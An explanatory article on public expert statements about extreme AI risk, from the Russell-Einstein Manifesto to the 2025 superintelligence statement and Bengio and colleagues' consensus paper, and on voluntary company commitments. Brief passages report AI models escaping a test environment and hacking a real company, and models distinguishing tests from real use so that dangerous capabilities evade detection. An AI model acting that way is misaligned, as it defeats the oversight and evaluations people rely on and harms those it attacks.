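# Expert statements on extreme AI risk and voluntary company commitments

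## What expert statements and company commitments are

Extreme AI risk is the possibility of very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI, including mass casualties, loss of human control and extinction. Since 2023, AI researchers have signed public statements and written joint papers urging governments to act on this risk. Over the same period, AI companies have published voluntary commitments about how they will build, test and release their models.

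Experts who sign a statement assert that a risk exists and call for action on it, while a company that makes a commitment promises something about its own conduct. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, several AI companies promised at the White House, among other things, to test their models before releasing them. People often discuss statements and commitments together, partly because some of the same people are behind both.

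A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct that no law required it to make. The promises that bear most on extreme risk come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Commitments range from a single sentence to a full safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Frameworks often contain if-then commitments, in which a company names the safety measures it will take if it finds particular dangerous capabilities in its systems. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major AI companies to make commitments of this kind. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological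 weapon, it will hold the model back until it has safeguards against that use. If a legislature wrote the same promise into law, it would become a binding rule, a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce.

| | Expert statement | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Individuals, mostly researchers, who sign in their own names | A company, through its executives |
| Who the audience is | Governments, companies, other researchers, the public | Governments, customers, investors, employees, the public |
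| Content | A claim about risk, usually with a request that others act | A promise about the company's own conduct |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly those who would have to act on the request | The company that makes the promise |
| What follows if others ignore it, or the company breaks it | The signers can repeat the warning or argue for it; nobody has broken his word | Critics can accuse the company of breaking its word; courts and regulators usually have no duty to enforce |

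How much the signers stand to lose affects how far a reader should trust each text. A professor who signs a warning about AI may lose some reputation and perhaps some goodwill among colleagues, but any regulation that followed would burden other people far more. A sceptic can fairly object that the professor gives up little by signing. Still, someone who neither gains nor loses from a regulation has less reason to shade the truth about whether the world needs it. A company has to give something up to keep its promise, so a kept promise is decent evidence that it takes the risk seriously. But the company also chooses the wording, and it can limit the promise to what it already meant to do.

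Expert warnings and company commitments also have to be checked in different ways. Events can prove a warning right or wrong, but if people heed it and no disaster follows, it may remain unclear whether the warning was correct. A commitment is a promise, so outsiders can check whether the company later kept it. How well they can do this depends on how precisely the company worded the promise.

Bengio and colleagues also want regulators to draw on the best company commitments when they set standards for every developer. That would reward careful companies, but it would also give the industry influence over its own rules, which can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation serves the industry rather than the public.

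### Statements, papers, reports and surveys

A reader who hears that experts agree about AI risk could be hearing about four rather different things.

The simplest kind of expert statement is the signed statement, a short public text, such as an open letter, that people endorse by name, usually without having written it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, kept its 2023 statement to one sentence because it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. A signature is evidence that the signer accepts the statement, but only weak evidence of their reasons or of which policies they would support.

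A consensus paper is an article that makes an argument over several pages, and its named authors agree on its claims and recommendations. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, is the best-known example in this field. Its 25 authors call it a "short consensus paper", and the consensus is among those 25. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, treats such papers as steps towards agreement on specific topics within smaller coalitions of experts, not as a substitute for a process open to the whole field.

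Governments sometimes commission a consensus report, in which a broad panel of experts reviews the evidence and may choose not to recommend any policy. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, led a group of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The group published the full report in time for the 2025 Paris summit, and the current edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

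It is debatable whether "consensus" is the right word for this. Bommasani, who thinks the report is the best summary of evidence available for AI policy, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus, by which he means general agreement among experts that develops over time from rigorous evidence. The report synthesises evidence and identifies agreement where it already exists. Bommasani found no established process for forming a consensus and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on that job. If he is right, the report is a better source for what the evidence shows than for what AI researchers agree governments should do.

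An opinion survey differs from all of these because its respondents don't endorse anything. Researchers ask a sample of experts the same questions and count the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is one such survey of AI experts; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. A list of signatures shows how many people signed, but not how many read the text and declined, or never saw it. A survey can at least count the people who answer no, though it misses the views of those who choose not to reply.

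Most signed statements and consensus papers are also policy advocacy, meaning they publicly urge governments or companies to take a particular course of action. Reports and surveys are not necessarily advocacy, although advocates often quote them.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Scientists were writing warnings of this kind long before they wrote any about AI. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a nuclear war would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought a modest but crucial first step would be an authoritative statement of scientific opinion on the subject. Albert Einstein agreed to sign one. Russell presented the statement in London on 9 July 1955. It has eleven signatories, most of them physicists, and the full text is in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*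 (1955).

The signers were careful about probability. They wrote that no expert would call the worst results of a war with hydrogen bombs certain, but that experts thought human extinction was possible and that nobody could be sure it would not happen. They also wrote that experts' opinions on the danger depended on knowledge, not politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Testing this would have taken a survey, but the signers cited only their own inquiries and did not say whom they had asked.

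Their resolution urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. It invited other scientists and the public to endorse it. The signers did not promise to do anything differently in their own laboratories, so the resolution was only an appeal. Even so, two of the eleven attached reservations. Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted the renunciation of war to specify war between states, and Hermann Muller wanted any reduction in armaments to be balanced across all of them.

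No government was obliged to reply to the signers, and the manifesto's clearest effect was among scientists. Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) describes how the manifesto led to a 1957 meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. That meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a standing organisation that brings together scientists from different countries. This is the organisation's own account of its origins, but it is plausible because there are few steps between the manifesto and the conferences.

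### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Two decades later a group of biologists signed a warning and committed to follow it themselves. In the early 1970s researchers were learning to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to test whether genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make cultured human cells cancerous, would work inside *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. Microbiologists who knew more than he did about biological hazards urged him to stop, and he called off the experiments in early 1972 (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

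The technique spread anyway. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, acting as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One was building new plasmids (small, self-copying pieces of bacterial DNA) that could give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting.

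They acknowledged that their concern rested on judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that deferring experiments might mean abandoning some worthwhile ones. People like themselves would bear much of that loss.

The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments was the first in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it. Time's *Doomsday* reports a partial precedent from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data, to keep it from the Germans. The precedent is only partial because the physicists wanted results withheld, while Berg's committee wanted to stop the experiments themselves.

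The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. They debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories contained the organisms properly. The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high, and matched them to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. It ruled out a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers urged individual scientists to follow these voluntary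 rules until national bodies had written codes of practice.

In July 1976 the NIH issued official guidelines that built on the Asilomar recommendations, with graded physical containment and specially weakened strains of bacteria. Legislators proposed various controls during the decade, but none became law. The guidelines were voluntary, but the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support, so laboratories that depended on its grants faced something close to a penalty for breaking them.

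The National Library of Medicine reports that within a few years, experience had shown the dangers to be minimal. One can conclude that the alarm was excessive, or that the short delay was worthwhile because it also calmed public fears. The bigger dispute was over who should decide which research went ahead. Peterson describes radical scientists who wanted the public to help decide, and reformists who thought scientists should take the lead because they had the expertise to weigh the risks. The reformists largely got their way at Asilomar, where the organisers had deliberately invited people who were doing the research or thinking of starting it. Those people knew the most about the hazards and also had the most to gain from resuming the research.

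Much of the episode's success came from its setting, which limits its use as a model for AI. The signers could list the experiments they meant, and one public agency paid for most of the field. Frontier developers rely on private investment and revenue, so no single public funder can cut off their funding.

### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar AI Principles

AI researchers reused the Asilomar name and venue in 2017. They had made a milder start in January 2015, when researchers from universities and industry signed an open letter calling for work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, as Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has since gathered 11,251 signatures. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Max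 Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated it, was looking for common ground between researchers who feared superhuman AI and researchers who thought the press had treated their field unfairly.

The letter drew broad agreement with a modest request. The signers recommended more research into AI systems that reliably do what people want, and attached a list of possible topics. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the three co-founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk, and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Many of them could do or fund this research, but the letter didn't commit any of them to it.

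The January 2017 conference produced a longer text. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers compiled existing views on managing AI, surveyed participants beforehand, had small groups revise the draft at the meeting, and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now has 5,720 signatures, including those of Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and of Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI at the time.

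That level of support could still hide disagreement. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, said he agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an imminent danger. He said he worried far more about job losses and terrorists.

California has endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles as guiding values for AI policy, according to *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. In April 2026, the secretariat of another conference at Asilomar adopted the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) after more than 100 experts discussed them.

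The 2017 principles can be read as an appeal or a promise, depending on who endorses them. Under the fifth, teams developing AI systems "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." From a law professor, this is advice to other people. Hassabis ran one of those teams, so from him it sounds like a commitment. Yet the principle mentions no company or date, and "should" is much weaker than "will". If DeepMind had later cut corners, a critic could have called Hassabis inconsistent but would have struggled to show which promise he had broken.

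Berg's 1974 letter is an expert statement that also contains a commitment. It reads as an appeal to colleagues, but its signers also agreed not to start two described types of experiment, and another biologist could have found out whether they kept to that. So the signer's job is a poor guide to whether a text contains a commitment. A better test is whether the text identifies someone who will do, or refrain from doing, a particular thing that an outsider could check. The letter passes this test, but the AI principles mostly fail it, even though executives signed them. The organisers' post *Statement on AI Extinction* lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers of the 2023 sentence on extinction. All three were building the kind of system the sentence was about, and they did not promise to build it differently when they signed.

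## How a signed statement is written and signed

Before publishing a signed statement, its organisers usually choose a claim, draft the text, recruit well-known signers in private, check identities and pick a launch date. They then invite everyone else to sign. These early choices largely determine who can sign and how much a signer has to accept.

The best-known texts on extreme AI risk since 2023 differ most in how much their signers ask for. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is several paragraphs long and makes a specific request. The Center for AI Safety's statement (May 2023) is a single sentence that proposes no policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is almost as short, but its signers want a prohibition.

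### Choosing the claim and drafting the text

The pause letter asked all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had been out for about a week. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, during which labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also asked for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Someone who agreed about the danger could still object to the six-month length, to GPT-4 as the dividing line, or to one of the longer-term measures.

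The letter did not define "more powerful". Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computation used in a training run. By then, well over a thousand people had signed the letter.

The institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook) and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, and they could either sign it as written or decline. At the 2017 Asilomar conference, the institute had let participants revise the principles and vote on each one. Drafting in a small group is faster, but fewer people can catch mistakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed his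 company was training GPT-5.

The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, published a single sentence calling extinction risk a global priority. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence statement instead of a longer letter in order to draw a broader consensus, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, thought that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* objected that the sentence leaves out what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them and who should do it. The objection is a little unfair about severity, since the sentence names extinction, but the other omissions are real and were deliberate.

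The 2025 signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. These conditions allow people who oppose superintelligence now but would accept it later to sign. The text does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public has consented, or how. The preamble defines superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release as later republished by the institute, refers to most cognitive tasks.

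People close to the statement also described it in different ways. Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, by then the institute's president, said in the same release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. The statement was 30 words long and did not explain how the prohibition would work, so people who held either view could sign it.

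### From a private list to a public launch

Organisers recruit prominent signers before they publish a statement. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the pause letter's early signers, reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. Roose reported that the Center for AI Safety also shared its one-sentence statement with a small group first.

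Working in private helps because few people want to be the first to say something alarming. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Hendrycks described the 2023 sentence as a "coming out" for industry leaders and said it was a misconception that there were only a handful of "doomers". The Center for AI Safety wanted to create common knowledge among worried experts. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who might look eccentric raising extinction alone risks less as one of several hundred signatories.

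Famous early signers also bring in later ones. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that the pause letter's main signatories gave it a chance of public impact. Organisers can also choose names to reach a particular audience. The 2025 list included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative media figures. The institute recruited them to try to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. A Republican official might care more about their opinion than about Bengio's, even though neither man is an authority on computer science.

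Somebody shared the Future of Life Institute's pause letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people maliciously added others' names before the organisers were ready. The institute then tightened its process and said that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, an assurance that did not cover the whole list. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). One commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction* preferred that approach because a list of public figures is quicker to verify and the number of names overwhelms readers less.

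Embargoes let newspapers prepare their stories in advance and publish together. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) has a time stamp of 4:01 UTC on 22 October, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests that the superintelligence statement was under embargo. The institute's website dates the statement to 22 September, so the organisers may have spent the month in between collecting names. On launch day they also released a national poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes further than the poll does, because not everyone who rejects the status quo rejects a race.

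The last step is to open the statement to public signatures, which organisers do with varying enthusiasm. After the Center for AI Safety launched its statement, another commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that no new signatures had appeared since at least the day before the announcement, which made it frustrating to recruit others. The Future of Life Institute has kept its lists open for years. It also added 5,000 signatures to the superintelligence statement at once, from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

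### Who signed, who didn't, and how many

Fortune (2023) reported that the pause letter's early signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI. Bengio and Russell also signed. Altman did not, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the sentence on extinction. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that this statement, which was 22 words long, was hardly more nuanced.

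Self-interest probably explains part of Altman's choice, since the pause would have stopped work at his company and the one-sentence statement required nothing of it. But it does not explain everyone who made the same switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, turned down the pause letter, which he thought should have asked for an indefinite halt, but he signed the Center for AI Safety statement. Bill Gates, who doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem, signed it too. The demand for a six-month pause had put off people who thought it too strong and people who thought it too weak, and both could accept the statement because it made no demand.

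Even the one-sentence statement did not attract everyone. The Center for AI Safety noted at the launch that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed but leaders from Meta had not. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had signed the much milder 2015 letter but did not sign this statement, though the centre may never have asked him to.

In 2025 Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed the superintelligence statement alongside evangelical leaders, actors, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them a bipartisan coalition. Hardin names no chief executives of frontier developers among the signers, which is unsurprising because a prohibition would have applied to these executives' own plans.

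| Text | When | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 29 March 2023 | More than 1,100 | Fortune |
| Pause letter | May 2023 | More than 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| Pause letter | 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | More than 350 | Roose |
| Superintelligence statement | Soon after 22 October 2025 | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
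| Superintelligence statement | Undated | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |
| Superintelligence statement | 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |

The pause letter's signature total seems to have fallen by about 18,000. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure included everyone who filled in the form, while the lower one includes only names that passed the institute's checks. Neither Struckman and Kupiec nor the institute explains the gap. The lower figure is safer to cite because it appears on the organiser's page.

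### The trade-off between content and breadth

Each clause in a statement gives people another reason not to sign it. Suppose that organisers invite 1,000 experts, that 80% of them accept any one clause, and that each expert signs only if they accept the whole text. If views on the clauses are independent, meaning that experts who accept one clause are no more or less likely to accept another, a statement with *k* clauses gets 1,000 × 0.8^*k* signatures. One clause gets 800 signatures, two get 640, and five get about 328.

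The result depends heavily on the assumption that objections to the clauses are independent of one another. If the same 200 experts reject every clause, the other 800 will sign a statement containing all five, as many as would sign one with a single clause. If each clause puts off a different 200, all 1,000 experts will object to something and nobody will sign. Views about AI probably cluster to some extent. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction is likely to reject a pause and a moratorium as well, so 328 may be too low.

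The two 2023 texts broadly fit the model, since Altman, Gates and Yudkowsky all rejected the long pause letter and accepted the short sentence on extinction. Signature totals are a poor test of the model. The pause letter got far more signatures, but the Future of Life Institute collected them from the public, while the Center for AI Safety counted executives, researchers and engineers. A fair comparison would require offering both texts to the same people.

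### Why people signed a letter they partly rejected

Another assumption in the model is that people sign only what they fully accept. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at MIT, tested something close to this by asking early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

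Almost none of the respondents had signed hoping to get a six-month pause, and some did not think a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document. He had weighed it up and found that on average it matched his beliefs.

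The signers wanted attention from different groups. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he expected them, rather than a thousand signatures, to make a difference. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when competition was pushing them to hurry. Others wanted the public to notice. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

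Their worries varied just as much. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario and talked instead about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, weapons, and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He thought any system more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop.

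If people judge the text as a whole and sign whenever they accept at least three of the five independent clauses, each with 80% support, about 942 of the 1,000 would sign. That is more than the 800 who would sign a single clause, but each signature would be less informative. The chance that an expert accepts a particular clause is about 83% for those who signed, compared with 80% for any expert before the launch, so a signature gives a reader almost no information about whether the signer accepts that clause.

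Some people, such as Vardi, will sign a text they mostly dislike, while others refuse because of the main demand alone. Struckman and Kupiec's study cannot show how common each type is, because they selected people who had signed the letter, which excluded anyone who declined over a single clause. They acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", and about three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. They wrote the paper for a university course and it was not peer reviewed, although interviewees approved how it represented them.

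Another problem is that the interviews took place in April and May 2023, when it was already fairly clear that the labs were not going to pause. By then, respondents could easily say they had never expected a pause. The central finding is still hard to dismiss, because respondents had little reason to invent disagreements with a letter they had signed, and a few clear cases are enough to refute the idea that a signature always means full agreement.

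### Coalitions and mass petitions

By 2026 organisers were writing for much wider groups than AI researchers. The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out on 4 March 2026. Its supporters wrote it in several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). It contains 33 principles under five themes, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power. (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* puts the number at 34.) The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels that show when people are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The declaration also repeats the demand to halt superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in, and calls for humans to be able to shut down powerful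 systems immediately, as The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reported.

On the strict model, a text with 33 independent clauses and 80% support for each would get less than one signature from 1,000 people. Yet the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of more than 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI. The drafting process probably explains much of the difference. Groups that write a text together can drop what any of them finds intolerable. They can also trade, so that a union gets its principles on work, a family organisation gets its principles on children, and each accepts the other's. The pause letter's signers could do neither, because they saw only the finished text.

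Bengio and Russell also endorsed the declaration, but its endorsers are not all experts. A teachers' union's endorsement is good evidence that a principle has organised political support, but it is little evidence about whether humans could lose control of an AI system, because teachers have no special knowledge of that question.

A mass petition depends even less on expertise. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks anyone online to sign a two-sentence statement. The first sentence warns that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it, and the second calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Online video creators lead the campaign, including Mark Rober, who has 83 million YouTube subscribers. The site advertises that the creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, but many people subscribe to several channels, and the total doesn't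 show how many people signed the petition.

The creators signed for reasons as mixed as those of the pause letter's signers. The maker of Joseph's Machines cited an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and was also worried about critical thinking and creativity, while Jenny Hoyos was worried about misinformation. They defer to others on the danger itself, signing "alongside a chorus of experts", and the site points to Pacing the Frontier, a letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. The form asks for a postal code so the organisers can send each signature to the signer's own representative.

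## How consensus papers and reports are negotiated

Most people who signed the pause letter could only accept or reject the organisers' text. Someone who joins a consensus paper as an author can usually ask for changes, and can withdraw if the others refuse. Authorship is therefore better evidence than a signature that someone accepts each claim, but negotiating a text this way only works for small groups. A commissioned report may involve a hundred or more people, so someone needs the power to settle their disagreements.

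### The *Science* paper and its authors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* began as a preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) released on 24 October 2023, eight days before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. A notice of the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) already called it a consensus paper. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. In the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, co-author Philip Torr said governments had agreed at the last summit that they needed to act, and should now move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

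The preprint had 24 authors, and Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined them for the journal version. The group included three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao) and four people at Chinese universities. The press release described all 25 as leading academic experts in AI and its governance. That description fits Yuval Noah Harari, a historian, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who died two months before publication, less well.

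The author list shows that serious concern about AI exists in more than one country and more than one branch of the field. It is much weaker evidence of how common that concern is, because anyone who rejected the main claims had no reason to become an author. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is not on the list.

The preprint's authors all listed university or research institute affiliations, but several also had ties to companies. In the accepted version, Bengio and colleagues disclosed that Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023 and that Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Pieter Abbeel was an investment partner at AIX Ventures. Hinton had left Google in May 2023, and Anca Dragan had joined Google DeepMind by the time the paper came out. Most of the recommendations would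 cost AI companies money, so these ties don't explain them well. Licensing may be an exception because it can protect established companies from newcomers.

### What the 25 authors recommended

In the best-known request, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. The University of Oxford put the share of AI publications that concern safety at only 1-3%. Bengio and colleagues justified the one-third figure by pointing to the stakes, without giving a calculation. The spending would also be hard to audit. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as safety or as product development.

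"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for governments to set up expert institutions that can act quickly, with much bigger budgets. According to its press release, the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. The paper proposed that regulators require developers to register frontier systems and report incidents. Regulators would also protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and test models before release. Some of these ideas later appeared in law. The paper also called for sparing small and predictable models from undue bureaucracy.

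Another proposal was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation already relies on them. The developer has to make the argument, which moves the burden of proof away from the regulator. This matters most when tests are unreliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that a test would detect it 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance is still about 4%. A regulator who must prove danger before acting would have to allow the model, while a developer who must show that the risk is below, say, 0.1% would need much more evidence.

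The authors also wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Such a rule can win support from people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Let *C* be the cost of a safety rule, *H* the harm it would prevent if a dangerous capability appeared, and *p* the probability that it appears. Imposing the rule immediately is worthwhile only if *pH* is greater than *C*. If *H* is five times *C*, someone who puts *p* at 10% should oppose the rule and someone who puts it at 60% should support it. But if the rule costs nothing until the capability appears, both should support it as long as *H* is greater than *C*.

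Voluntary commitments are weak where they depend on someone noticing a dangerous capability in time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the latest International AI Safety Report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The authors said governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict these systems' autonomy in key social roles, and halt their development or deployment when worrying capabilities appear. They said governments should also be able to require security that would withstand hackers working for a state. Governments would hold these powers in reserve, but the authors wanted them to start building the necessary capacity immediately.

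### Company promises as a bridge

Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make if-then commitments to "bridge the time until regulations are complete". They wanted these commitments to be detailed and independently scrutinised.

Co-author Stuart Russell presented the paper differently. In the University of Oxford press release, he said it called for strict government regulation, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", and that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. The release's summary of the recommendations doesn't mention if-then commitments, and it calls for replacing voluntary risk assessments with ones that have enforceable consequences.

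Russell was describing his end goal, and the paper accepts promises only as an interim measure, so the two accounts are compatible. They differ in emphasis, though, and a company could exploit the difference. It could publish an if-then commitment, point out that 25 eminent experts had asked for one, and argue that a law was no longer necessary. The authors did not say how long the interim should last or what should happen if legislators never completed the legislation.

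Defenders of self-regulation would reply that companies know their own systems best and can revise a promise faster than a parliament can amend a law. Regulators could then see which promises worked before making them compulsory. Companies announced roughly this kind of promise at the Seoul summit the next day.

### A consensus paper on a subject without consensus

Bengio and colleagues call their article a consensus paper in the abstract of the manuscript that *Science* accepted, and acknowledge there that researchers lack consensus on how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The October 2023 abstract did not include this acknowledgment, so they added it during revision, perhaps because a reviewer objected to calling the article a consensus paper. The journal's own abstract is a single sentence on the need for research and governance, and includes neither the label nor the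 acknowledgment.

There is strictly no contradiction, because the label "expert consensus paper" refers only to agreement among the authors. But a minister who hears it may well assume that the paper reports what most experts think. "Joint paper" would have been a more accurate label, though a less impressive one.

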